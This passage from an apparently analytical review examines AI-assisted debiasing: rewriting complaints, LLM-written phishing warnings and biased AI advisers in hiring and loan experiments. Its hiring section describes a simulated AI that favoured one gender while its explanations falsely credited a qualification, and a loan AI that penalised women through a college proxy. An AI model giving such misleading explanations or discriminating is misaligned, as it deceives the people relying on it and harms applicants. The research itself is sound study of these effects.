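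Models newer than GPT-4 may well leave fewer traces, but the human editors' difficulty suggests that part of the problem is in the text itself. A customer who writes that a camera broke after two days is reporting a negative fact, and an editor could hide the sentiment completely only by deleting that fact. *Can AI Debias the News?* has a better goal for complaints, which is to lower the intensity and keep the judgment.

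A newer system had only modest success even at reducing emotional intensity. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026), two modes of rewriting reduced a measure of emotional stimulus by 13% and 19% across 800 texts. For world news, one mode had no effect (0.659 before and 0.660 after), perhaps because the events themselves were upsetting. The rewritten texts were also harder to read, with readability scores 24% and 14% lower. Shin and colleagues found that clearer complaints get higher ratings, so a less readable copy would put the customer at a disadvantage unrelated to emotion.

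Cues that have less to do with the content are easier to remove. Barker and Kazakov (2023), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, had ChatGPT rewrite 10,000 reviews of Disneyland parks to hide which country the writer came from. A classifier named the right country for 50.5% of the original reviews and 32.9% of those in neutral English. Always naming the most common country would be right 25% of the time, so the rewriting removed more than two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over that baseline.

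Making every review sound as if an Englishman had written it worked nearly as well (35.6%), because a cue that appears in every review can't help tell the writers apart. The star rating was as easy to predict as before, but that is a weak test of whether the content was preserved. ChatGPT had to fit reviews of up to 100 words into 50 tokens (words or parts of words), so it must have dropped many details that a complaint handler would need.

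A classifier can detect traces of a cue that may not influence a person. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues say that GPT-4-class models sometimes rewrote a review so that people struggled to tell whether the original was positive. Traces left in a rewritten text may therefore do little harm when the text is shown to people.

Lost or altered facts are more serious, because they, rather than the cue, may be the reason for a different verdict on the copy. Suppose an assistant makes 100 pairs, and 10 of the copies are missing an important fact. In 5 of these 10, the reviewer judges the copy differently from the original, and rightly, because the copy makes a weaker case. In the other 90 pairs, the cue alone changes the verdict 9 times. A reviewer who took all 14 changes as signs of bias would be wrong about 5 of them, more than a third, even though only a tenth of the copies were faulty.

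The assistant can safely say that only the cue has changed when the cue is a threat it can simply delete. Removing anger or a demand requires rewriting the text, so the assistant should say that whether only the cue has changed depends on the quality of the rewrite.

### Why a comparison might help

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in all, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They prompted participants to consider the opposite either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being told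 to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The instruction to be fair resembles a vague bias reminder, and the altered materials resemble a counterfactual text. But a copy without the cue isn't really an opposite, so the result doesn't clearly favour showing one. The kettle message without its threat asks for the same refund on the same grounds, and it gives the reviewer no reason to suspect that, say, the customer had dropped the kettle. An assistant that followed Lord and colleagues closely would ask the reviewer to think of reasons the complaint might be wrong.

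Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), used this approach against anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it. Experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by a given number after listing arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counter-arguments added up, which suggests that the arguments offset the pull rather than prevent it. The £60 in the kettle message could be an anchor for a shop deciding how much to pay. A copy without the £60 gives the reviewer no argument against that sum, and a reviewer who has read the original has already seen the number.

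Research on joint evaluation offers another reason to expect a benefit. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) cites a study in which people were willing to pay more for a small portion of ice cream in an overfilled tub than for a large portion in an underfilled one when they saw only one of the two. When they saw both, they offered more for the large portion. How full the tub looks is a surface cue, and it matters less when people can compare the amounts directly.

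Bohnet and colleagues tested whether comparison would have a similar effect in hiring. Students first did two rounds of either sums or word searches. Another 554 students then played employers. For each candidate, they saw the first-round score, gender and a few irrelevant details. They could choose a candidate they were shown or take a random person from the pool, where the average first-round score was 10. They earned $1 for each correct answer the person they chose had given in the second round.

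In separate evaluation, the employer saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10. In joint evaluation, the employer saw a man and a woman together, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10. Scores in the first round predicted scores in the second, but gender did not, so gender was only a surface cue.

| Choice in the sums task | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
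| Chose the woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

Over both tasks, the share of employers who chose the weaker candidate fell from about 51% in separate evaluation to about 8% in joint evaluation. The number of options explains part of the drop, since an employer choosing at random would pick a given candidate half the time in separate evaluation and a third of the time in joint evaluation, but it doesn't explain a fall to 8%. Comparing candidates made decisions better as well as fairer, because an employer who chose the weaker candidate could expect to earn less than with a random person from the pool.

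The employers compared two people with different scores, so each score helped them judge the other. In a counterfactual pair, however, the facts are the same and only the cue differs, so the comparison makes the cue more conspicuous but doesn't help the reviewer judge the facts.

Bohnet and colleagues suggest that their result may arise because comparing candidates makes people think more carefully, or because the additional candidate gives them information that corrects a stereotype. An invented copy contains no new information about customers, so it could help only by making the reviewer think more carefully.

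An assistant could match the experiment more closely by showing the kettle message next to a genuine complaint about a kettle that failed after 40 days. The comparison would draw attention to the 30-day limit instead of the tone. Researchers have also had AI judges evaluate texts side by side, but those results may not apply to people.

### Three ways to display the copy

An assistant can show only the copy without the cue, show it side by side with the original, or show it first and the original afterwards. No experiment seems to have compared these three options.

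Showing only the copy without the cue necessarily removes the cue's effect, regardless of how it affects accuracy. If the reviewer sees the same text whether or not the customer made a threat, they can't treat the two cases differently.

Blind auditions are a well-known example of hiding a cue. Bohnet and colleagues point to evidence that blind evaluation makes orchestras more likely to choose women. A screen hides the musician without changing the music, but an assistant that hides anger has to rewrite the text the reviewer is supposed to judge.

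*Same Facts, Different Remedy* tested AI systems that decide complaints by having a model first rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the gap between writers of different education by 94% and the gap between writers of different social status by 87%, though both gaps were already small. The system remained about as sensitive to the facts. Another system had slightly favoured older and college-educated writing styles, and the rewriting reversed both gaps. The rewritten complaints were also considerably more formal, so the standard style had cues of its own, though they were the same for all customers.

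Showing only the copy without the cue is also the riskiest option when the cue carries evidence. In the earlier example where threats are more common among valid complaints, hiding them from the swayed reviewer would lower accuracy by four points. An organisation that shows only this copy therefore assumes that the cue is useless or misleading, and it might not know whether that is true.

The reviewer also cannot notice that the date of the fault is missing from the copy. And a shop needs to know when a customer is about to sue it, whatever the threat implies about the kettle.

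When the two versions appear side by side, the reviewer can check the edited copy against the original and still treat the threat as evidence. But the threat, like any anchor in the text, has already had a chance to influence the reviewer. By choosing which words to take out, the assistant also implies that they shouldn't count. The reviewer may then ignore those words or hold them against the customer, even when they are evidence and still visible in the original.

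When reviewers first read the copy without the cue, they make a provisional decision, then read the original and can revise that decision. They choose an initial sum before seeing any anchor the copy omits, and still get to see all the evidence. The main risk is that they stick to their first answer even when the original gives them good reason to change it. They then lose some of the value of an informative cue, though less than if they never saw it. Reading two texts also takes time, which reviewers with a long queue may not have.

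This order also leaves a record of the cue's effect. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 complaints that contain threats, and upholds 80 after reading the copies and 110 after reading the originals. If the reviewer never changes from upholding to rejecting, the threats, or facts missing from the copies, changed 30 decisions. The organisation can investigate those 30 complaints. If more than half are valid, the changes made the decisions more accurate, and telling reviewers to ignore threats would be a mistake.

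The value of threats and demands as evidence is usually unknown, so showing the copy without them before the original seems the best option to test. Showing only the edited copy makes more sense for cues that are plainly irrelevant and easy to cut, such as the customer's name.

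## Phishing warnings that say what would have made a message safe

The sender of a phishing message poses as a bank, an employer or another trusted party to get the recipient to open a harmful link or give away a password. Many of these messages rely on a threat or a reward. The US Federal Trade Commission lists common stories, including a problem with the recipient's account, a government refund and a coupon for free goods. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024), an analysis of 200 phishing emails, quotes a typical threat: "Due to a recent security issue, your account is temporarily deactivated."

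Phishing is a useful setting for studying such cues because researchers know the correct answer for each message, which most of the complaint studies lacked. Take an invented message:

> We will close your mailbox in 24 hours. Sign in here to keep your messages.

Removing the deadline wouldn't change whether this message is phishing, which depends on who sent it and where the link leads. It would still be a fraud if the link leads to a fake sign-in page, and still be genuine if the mail provider really sent it.

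Urgency alone therefore can't show whether a message is phishing. *PiMRef* (2025) tested a phishing detector's explanations on 20 volunteers, using five phishing emails that posed as conference or journal invitations and five genuine account-security notices. The researchers chose the notices because their urgent tone resembles phishing, so anyone who treated urgency as a sign of phishing would have done badly on this set.

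### Five versions of a warning

Email software can't identify every phishing message with certainty, so it often shows a warning and leaves the decision to the user. These warnings can greatly reduce clicks on phishing links. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a field study at a large company, employees who saw no warnings clicked on simulated phishing links 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who saw short warnings and 1,289 for those who saw detailed ones, so the extra detail added little.

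Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, tested whether the kind of explanation matters. Their 750 participants played an office worker called Alice and believed they were trying out a new email program. The inbox held two phishing emails and 12 genuine ones. Participants saw a warning if they clicked the link in a phishing email or in one of the genuine emails, which served as a false alarm. They could go back or use a less prominent link to continue.

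Five groups of 150 people were shown phishing warnings. One group saw warnings written by experts. The other four saw warnings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B, two language models from 2024, in one of two styles. A feature-based warning named a suspicious feature, explained the danger and described what could happen to the user. A counterfactual warning named the feature, said what would have made the email safe and gave an example of a safe link.

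One phishing email posed as Instagram and had a link made up of numbers. In its feature-based warning, Claude called this "a deceptive trick to send you to a fake website" and added that "attackers will gain control of your Instagram account" if the user entered their details. In its counterfactual warning, Claude also pointed out the numbers, then wrote, "The email would have been safe if the link used Instagram's actual website name."

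Only the feature-based warnings describe a stolen account or password, so any difference in behaviour between the two styles could come from fear of those consequences rather than from the counterfactual. The counterfactuals also have weaker support than the model counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The researchers told each model which feature to explain, and the model wrote a plausible condition for safety. Nobody tested that condition by changing the link and rerunning a phishing detector.

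The experiment did not compare warnings with explanations to warnings without them. Cau and colleagues considered that comparison settled by *Enhancing Phishing Defenses* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 900 participants. According to their summary, feature-based explanations cut clicks on phishing links from 20.8% to 11.8%. But that result can't show that a counterfactual explanation is better than a plain warning, because it concerns only feature-based ones. The data for the expert-written warnings also come from the earlier experiment, so the comparison between experts and models is less reliable than if participants had been randomly assigned to both groups at the same time.

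### Real phishing and false alarms

The main measure was the click-through rate, the share of warnings after which the participant continued to the link. A lower rate is better for phishing emails, but Cau and colleagues count a higher rate as better for the genuine email, because a participant who turns back misses a genuine page over a false alarm.

On the phishing emails, Claude's feature-based warnings had the lowest rate, at 7.5% or 8.9% (the paper gives both figures), while Llama's had a rate of 14.6% or 14.3%. Cau and colleagues compared these two groups and the expert-written group with a chi-square test, which checks whether groups differ by more than chance would usually produce. They report the result (χ² = 5.86, two degrees of freedom) as significant at *p* = 0.05, but the exact value is about 0.053, slightly above their threshold. After correction for multiple comparisons, the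 difference between Claude and Llama had a *p* of 0.084.

The difference between Claude's warnings and the experts' was not significant either. Cau and colleagues go too far in concluding that Claude can replace the experts without weakening protection, because each group saw at most 300 warnings about phishing. That leaves a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on a difference between groups, so one group could be noticeably better than the other without the test detecting it.

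Feature-based warnings did slightly better than counterfactual ones on the phishing emails, but the difference was not significant. On the genuine email, 14.06% of people continued after a feature-based warning and 10.00% after a counterfactual one, which was not a significant difference either. Even if all 300 people in each condition saw the false alarm, the margin of error would be larger than the gap.

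Cau and colleagues present the 10.00% as support for counterfactuals, and recommend them where false alarms are a serious problem. By their own criterion, the figure counts against counterfactuals, because fewer people reached the genuine page than with the feature-based warnings. The feature-based warnings did better on both kinds of email, but neither difference was significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer either style.

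Llama's feature-based warnings show how little an explanation can improve accuracy. Participants continued to the phishing links 14.6% of the time and to the genuine link 14.4% of the time, so they didn't distinguish between them. Claude's feature-based warnings did somewhat better, with participants continuing to the genuine link about 14% of the time, judging from the combined figure for both models.

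Someone who heeded every warning would have been right about two out of three emails, or 67%. A rough calculation from the click-through rates puts participants' accuracy at about 62% with Llama's feature-based warnings and 65% or 66% with Claude's, so neither group did better than someone who heeded every warning. Most participants also heeded the false alarm, which the experiment counts as overreliance.

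That is less worrying than it sounds, for two reasons. Losing a password usually does more harm than missing a notice, so a cautious user can reasonably accept many false alarms. Turning back also isn't always a mistake. The FTC advises people who have an account with the company to contact it through a website or phone number they know is real, not through the email. A participant who planned to do that would still count as misled by the warning.

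### Why a warning can help with one and hurt with the other

A warning can change how cautious people are, or it can help them tell phishing from genuine email. Suppose 100 people see a warning about a phishing email and another 100 see one about a genuine email. After a mild warning, 20 continue to the phishing site and 40 to the genuine one. More frightening wording might halve both numbers, to 10 and 20. That would keep 10 more people off the phishing site and 20 more off the genuine one, without making anyone better at telling the two apart. If a warning improved their judgment, 10 might continue to the phishing site and 60 to the genuine one.

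Signal detection theory, which some phishing researchers use, separates how cautious people are from how well they tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Cues in the email itself can also change people's caution without improving their judgment. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) describes a study in which appeals to authority combined with scarcity, such as a limited-time offer, were the most likely to arouse suspicion, whether the email was phishing or legitimate.

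By this reasoning, the feature-based warnings should have lowered clicks on both kinds of email, because they describe stolen passwords. The counterfactuals should have raised clicks on both, because they describe a safe link. The result for the genuine email was the opposite. This may be chance, or the content of that email may explain it.

The email was a Facebook security notice in which the words "protect your account" linked to a page on Facebook's site. Claude wrote in its counterfactual that the link led to a Facebook address containing the word "hacked", and that the email would have been safe if the visible text had matched the destination. It gave another Facebook address as a safe example. Readers who understand web addresses might notice that both addresses were on the same site and that the email was already safe, but others may have noticed only the word "hacked".

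The condition was also a poor test of safety, since plenty of genuine emails put a link behind words like "click here". It might accurately describe what triggered a warning, but meeting it does not make an email safe.

Other studies reach different conclusions about whether explanations help with false alarms. Buono, Desolda and colleagues (2023), in *Let warnings interrupt the interaction and explain*, found in an experiment with 300 participants that explanations helped people keep genuine emails that the software had wrongly flagged. Greco and colleagues concluded that false alarms may need simpler warnings without explanations. *APOLLO* (2024), which presents the tool whose prompts Cau and colleagues adapted, reports that the tool's explanations support users well in spotting false alarms. This finding is based on questionnaires about how 20 people perceived the warnings, not on what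 they did with flagged emails.

### Trust, perceived risk and clarity

After the task, participants rated the warnings. The five groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the warning or how much risk they felt it described, but they did differ in how well they understood it (*p* = 0.003 on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ratings across groups). Participants found Llama's warnings, in both styles, easier to understand than the experts'. Yet Llama's feature-based warnings had the highest click-through rate on phishing of the three feature-based versions. A developer who chose the warning users rated clearest might therefore choose one that protects them less.

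Trust may also lead people to rely too much on a warning. Among people who saw Llama's feature-based warning on the genuine email, the odds of continuing fell by more than half with each extra point of trust on the five-point scale. This is one of many regression results, however, and could be due to chance.

The warning's style did affect what people thought the danger was. When asked what the warning meant, readers of the feature-based versions mentioned a risk to personal information 61 times and a malicious link 29 times, while readers of the counterfactual versions mentioned them 29 and 58 times. Both groups were largely repeating what they had read in the warnings, but this at least shows that many had taken in the explanation.

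### What the counterfactuals change

All the counterfactuals in this experiment change the link, not the sender, the deadline or an offer. One replaces a string of numbers with a company's name, another moves a misplaced ".com", and the last makes the link's visible text match its destination.

The Phish Scale, a guide from the US standards agency NIST (2023) to rating how hard phishing emails are to detect, lists disguised links and imitation web addresses under technical indicators. It puts time pressure and threats under language and content, and offers that are too good to be true under common tactics. By this classification, the counterfactuals change the technical evidence but not the persuasive wording.

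So the experiment provides little evidence about removing a persuasive cue. In the mailbox message, the link is part of the substance and the 24-hour deadline is the surface cue. A counterfactual about the link shows the reader what better evidence would look like. Deleting the deadline would instead let the reader consider whether they would still sign in without the hurry. Telling them that the message would be safe without the deadline would be wrong, because the link would still lead to the same place.

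Pointing to the evidence lets the reader apply the same check to the next email, but the check has to be sound. Checking for Instagram's actual website name is a good test. For a fake Amazon email, however, both models suggested that the message could have passed as safe if the web address had ended in ".com". Fraudsters can register such addresses too, so this advice would replace one surface cue with another.

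The same software can also look for persuasive wording. One of the prompts that Cau and colleagues took from *APOLLO* has the model list the persuasion principles in an email, such as authority or scarcity, and identify the wording that uses each one. A developer could use that list to make copies of the email without the persuasive wording, but a test of those copies would have to include genuine emails with real deadlines. Otherwise, people could score well by distrusting every deadline.

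### How recipients read urgency and rewards

Removing a cue helps most if the cue makes people more likely to fall for the message, but recipients often treat pressure as a reason for suspicion. NIST's Phish Scale reflects both possibilities. It counts each threat as a clue that makes a phishing email easier to detect, but treats worry about the consequences of not clicking as making the email harder to detect.

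In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers to rate simulated phishing emails, then explain what was and was not convincing about the ones they had rated highest and lowest.

| Feature of the email | Mentioned as convincing | Mentioned as a reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, favour or reward | 72 | 23 |
| Urgency or pressure | 43 | 39 |
| What the email asked them to do | 38 | 123 |
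| Use of email rather than another channel | 4 | 58 |

Urgency could make a message more or less convincing. One participant said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?" Rewards mostly added credibility, but one participant who said that a $100 gift card added "a sense of legitimacy and motivation" also found a reward "a bit too promotional for a real internal survey".

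Francia and colleagues didn't compare the same email with and without a cue, so these counts don't measure a cue's effect. People may also be wrong about what swayed them. Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, which may have made them quicker to see pressure as a trick. The study included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether suspicion of urgency makes people more accurate.

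A smaller interview study suggests a similar split. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) reports on interviews with 25 people about text messages, eight of whom mentioned urgent wording. Two said it made them more likely to click, one because "if there's an issue with my account, I want to fix it right ...". The other six said it made them less likely to.

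A bias reminder about urgency would therefore reach many people who already distrust it, and could lead them to ignore genuine security notices. A reminder about rewards seems more promising, since more recipients take a reward as a sign that the message is real. Directing attention to what the email asks for might be better still. Participants in Francia and colleagues' study already treated this as a reason for doubt about three times as often as a reason for belief, and a request for a password is more directly relevant than tone to whether an email is genuine.

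Records of real behaviour also suggest that people differ in the cues they fall for. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. They coded each email for cues such as urgency, authority and financial appeal. In their main model, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 7 percentage points. The increase was 4 points if the two emails shared no cues and 11 points if they had all the same cues. Some of this may reflect lasting differences between employees, and the average increase was only 1.4 points in a more conservative model.

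Employees who clicked saw an educational page straight away, and some of these pages discussed emotions or mental shortcuts. After such a page, a click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 after a page with none of the design features the researchers coded. This is some evidence that bias reminders help, but the page appeared only after the mistake. With just 17 campaigns, it is also hard to separate the effect of one feature from everything else that differed. All the emails were phishing, so an employee who had stopped clicking on all links would have counted as a success.

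## Gender bias in AI-assisted hiring and parole decisions

A surface cue, such as a candidate's gender in hiring, can sway an AI assistant as well as the person it advises. A model counterfactual could expose the bias by showing that the AI would have recommended a rejected woman if she had been a man. But a counterfactual that mentions only her qualifications could make the same recommendation look well reasoned.

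Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had people act as hiring managers and make 60 choices, each between two candidates. Each candidate had scores from 2 to 10 for experience, references, soft skills and education, and an AI-generated photo, which was the only sign of gender. Participants made 20 choices alone, 20 with advice from an AI assistant and 20 more alone, so that Kuhl and Bush could see whether the AI still influenced choices after its advice stopped.

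The assistant was really a simple rule. In the 14 of 20 pairs where a man and a woman competed, it always recommended the man to two of the four groups and the woman to the other two. When both candidates had the same gender, it recommended the one with the higher total score. Half the groups saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw a model counterfactual, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

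The results cover 294 people, after Kuhl and Bush excluded 69 for signs of careless answering. When the candidates were comparable, participants followed the AI about 70% of the time, and the counterfactuals made no significant difference. Choosing at random would have led to 50% agreement with the AI. But nobody made the middle 20 choices without a biased AI, so it is unclear how much of the agreement was due to the advice.

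In *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment on race by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), 528 people screened similarly qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. This suggests that people who show no overall bias on their own can still adopt an AI's bias.

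Only 8 of Kuhl and Bush's 294 participants mentioned a systematic bias in the AI. The question was optional and open-ended, "Did you notice anything about the AI tool?", and about a third left it blank or wrote nothing substantive. More might have recognised the bias if asked about it directly. Still, 51 people tried to work out how the AI chose, suggesting, for example, that it favoured education or the candidate on the left.

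### A counterfactual that names the wrong cause

The counterfactuals can't have helped these people, because they were false whenever a man competed with a woman. The rule always recommended the favoured gender, so no increase in candidate B's education score would have changed the outcome. An accurate statement would have been "If candidate B had been a man, I would have recommended candidate B." Instead, the software selected a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker and presented it as the reason.

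The experiment therefore tested plausible excuses for a biased recommendation, not counterfactuals derived from a model, as Wachter and colleagues proposed. Real systems could produce similar excuses that are true. Suppose an AI adds three points to every man's score and rejects a woman who would otherwise have beaten a male candidate by one point. It would have recommended her if she had been a man, or if her education score had been three points higher. Both counterfactuals are true, but a recruiter who sees only the one about education won't learn of the bias.

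*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that estimates how many points a candidate's protected attributes added or removed in each application. The method flags the decisions that these attributes changed and explains why. The paper leaves to future work a human study of whether these explanations change reviewers' decisions.

### Correction or overcorrection?

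To measure lasting effects, Kuhl and Bush looked only at choices between a man and a woman with equal total scores, where qualifications gave no reason to prefer either. For each person, they calculated:

**bias shift = male bias after the AI phase − male bias before it**

A positive shift is towards choosing men, and a negative shift is towards choosing women. Participants who had seen no counterfactuals shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, much as people in an earlier medical experiment kept making an AI's errors after they stopped working with it. Participants who had seen counterfactuals shifted the other way, for example towards women after working with an AI that favoured men.

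This reversal is the study's most striking result, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 130 participants, 31 to 37 per group, had suitable pairs both before and after the AI phase. A rough calculation from the spread of scores suggests that most had only one or two of these pairs per phase. The test (*p* = 0.003) indicates that the AI's bias had a different effect with counterfactuals than without, but it doesn't establish that either shift on its own differs from zero.

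If the reversal is real, whether it is a correction or an overcorrection depends on the standard. If the standard is the person's own earlier behaviour, fully correcting for the AI's influence would mean a shift of zero. Participants who saw counterfactuals went past that point, so by this standard they overcorrected.

The other standard is equal treatment, which for equally qualified candidates means choosing men about half the time. Suppose both counterfactual groups chose men 40% of the time before using the AI. The group with the male-biased AI then drops to 30%, twice as far from equal treatment as before, and the group with the female-biased AI rises to 50%, which is equal treatment. Two groups that start from the same place and move in opposite directions can't both get closer to 50%. By the same logic, one of the groups that adopted the AI's bias may have ended up treating men and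 women more equally than before.

Kuhl and Bush report how much each group shifted but not where it started, so readers can't tell which groups moved closer to equal treatment. The pairs with equal scores also can't show whether decisions became more accurate, because neither candidate was better qualified. The pairs with unequal scores would show an improvement if participants who had seen counterfactuals chose the better-qualified candidate more often afterwards. Kuhl and Bush have published their data, so others could check both the starting points and the accuracy.

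They suggest that the reversal is a form of psychological reactance, in which the counterfactuals made people dimly aware of the bias and they pushed back against it. But these people had followed the AI about as often as the others while it was advising them, and trusted it about as much, which is odd if they were reacting to its bias. The counterfactuals may instead have changed how participants saw the candidates. According to each one, the rejected candidate would have been chosen with a single higher score, which may have made candidates of that gender seem unlucky or nearly good enough. Participants would then have taken a statement about the AI as information about the person, as some judges did when they read counterfactuals about defendants.

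In a study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before they screened candidates. This increased their selection of candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status by 13%. The candidates were similarly qualified, so the increase doesn't show that the test improved people's decisions.

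### More overrides, but no better judgment

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2023) used explanations that openly pointed to gender in a task with correct answers. The 600 participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, a judgment that matters when recruiters search for candidates online. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned a small bonus for every correct decision.

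One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The highlighted words were relevant to the job for one of these groups, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and associated with gender for the other, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". The explanations came from two real models, each trained on one kind of word. Schoeffer and colleagues picked biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so all participants saw the same recommendations and only the apparent reasons differed.

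The table gives the results as percentages of all decisions.

| Highlighted words | Overrode the AI | Overrode it when it was wrong | Overrode it when it was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 25.0% | 15.5% | 59.5% |
| Job-related | 39.0% | 23.0% | 16.0% | 56.9% |
| Gendered | 43.5% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 58.0% |

Participants who saw gendered words overrode the AI significantly more often than those who saw job-related words, by 4.5 percentage points. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw gendered words made more good overrides (by 0.7 points) and more bad ones (by 2.3 points). Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups.

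Highlighting gendered words seems to have made participants more suspicious without making them better judges, as with the phishing warnings. The AI was wrong about 6 of the 14 people. Without explanations, participants overrode about 58% of its wrong recommendations and 27% of its correct ones. With the words highlighted, they overrode about 60% and 31%. Both rates rose, but the gap between them didn't widen.

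The choice of biographies also meant that people couldn't become more accurate just by distrusting the AI. Twelve of the 14 recommendations matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers, and half of those were wrong. Someone who accepted all the AI's advice would have been right about 8 of the 14 people, as would someone who rejected every stereotyped recommendation and accepted the other two. In real hiring, an AI that relied on gendered words might make more errors than one that used relevant words, and overriding it more often could then improve accuracy.

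Highlighting gendered words made errors more equal. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors and 21.9% of the men professors for teachers. With gendered words highlighted, they mistook 36.6% of the women and 26.9% of the men, which halved the gap from about 19 points to 10. But errors about men rose by about as much as errors about women fell. Highlighting job-related words instead widened the gap to 24 points, although the recommendations were the same. Participants were apparently more willing to accept stereotyped advice when the reasons given for it looked innocent.

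Participants' sense of fairness did not help them tell the AI's right recommendations from its wrong ones either. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fairness of the AI's procedures at 2.54 on average when they saw gendered words and 3.53 when they saw job-related ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Participants who gave lower ratings overrode both right and wrong recommendations more often.

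Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* quotes De-Arteaga as saying that the explanations don't "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The results support her claim about quality. Whether they support her claim about fairness depends on how fairness is defined, because highlighting gendered words brought the error rates for men and women closer together.

### When gender is hidden behind a proxy

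An AI can discriminate by gender without using gender directly if it uses a proxy, a feature correlated with gender. An explanation may name the proxy, but a reader who doesn't know about the correlation will see nothing wrong with it.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* before Kuhl and Bush ran their study. Their 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of an AI biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and the AI penalised women's colleges. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction.

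Participants judged ten applicants, received a disclosure (a bias reminder about the AI) and then judged ten more. Everyone learned that the AI had favoured men, predicting on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Some participants who saw applicants' colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women. The rest learned only that an AI can discriminate through proxies, with postcode as a proxy for race given as the example.

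Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by gender parity, the share of women accepted divided by the share of men accepted. A value of 1 means equal acceptance rates. The AI alone scored about 0.67. The table shows how parity changed, with asterisks marking changes that were significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Change | Gender shown | College shown |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13* | −0.10* |
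| Disclosing the AI's bias to people with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Disclosing both the bias and the colleges' link to gender to people with explanations | not tested | +0.16* |
| Explanations and all disclosures, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Explanations alone made decisions less equal in both cases. When the chart showed gender, people noticed the problem and rated the AI's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale, but they still accepted fewer women than people who saw no chart did. When the chart showed colleges, the fairness rating didn't change significantly, and some participants accepted the AI's assessment of the colleges. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

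Explanations also raised accuracy, by about 4 percentage points when gender was shown and 2 when the college was shown. The gain arose because Goyal and colleagues assigned genders to real loan records so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. This made gender evidence about repayment, like the threat in the earlier example, which was more common in valid complaints. Relying on gender made people more accurate, but they treated applicants less equally. We can infer little from this about real lending, where the relationship between gender and repayment may be weaker or absent.

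Telling participants about the link between colleges and gender helped them see the bias. Among participants who saw explanations, the share who said they had disagreed with the AI because it was unfair to one gender rose by 22 percentage points for those told of the link, but only 3 points for those who weren't. One participant suspected the AI of penalizing a women's college and objected that it "placed a strong negative value on the college".

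The effect on decisions is less clear. Learning about both the bias and the link raised parity by 0.16, while learning about the bias alone raised it by 0.10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both disclosures also lowered accuracy by about 2 points, as expected in data where gender predicts repayment. Some participants had trouble remembering which colleges were for women, so a label next to each name might work better than a chart shown once.

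The same disclosures didn't significantly change parity for people without explanations, even when they changed how fair the AI seemed. Explanations and disclosures together didn't improve parity over having neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm the explanations caused, which makes them useful where an organisation has to provide explanations anyway.

Disclosing an AI's bias also can't help people who conclude that the bias is justified. After learning of the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Other people may prefer not to know about the bias. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes research on loan decisions by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which people skipped explanations that could have revealed whether race or gender had played a part, most often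 when their bonuses depended on repayment.

Explanations increased agreement with the AI's bias in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment but reversed its influence in Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Goyal and colleagues measured decisions made with the AI's advice in view, while the reversal appeared only after the advice had stopped. The loan charts also showed what had influenced the AI, while the hiring counterfactuals named a qualification that hadn't.

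### Charts of the AI's bias in parole decisions

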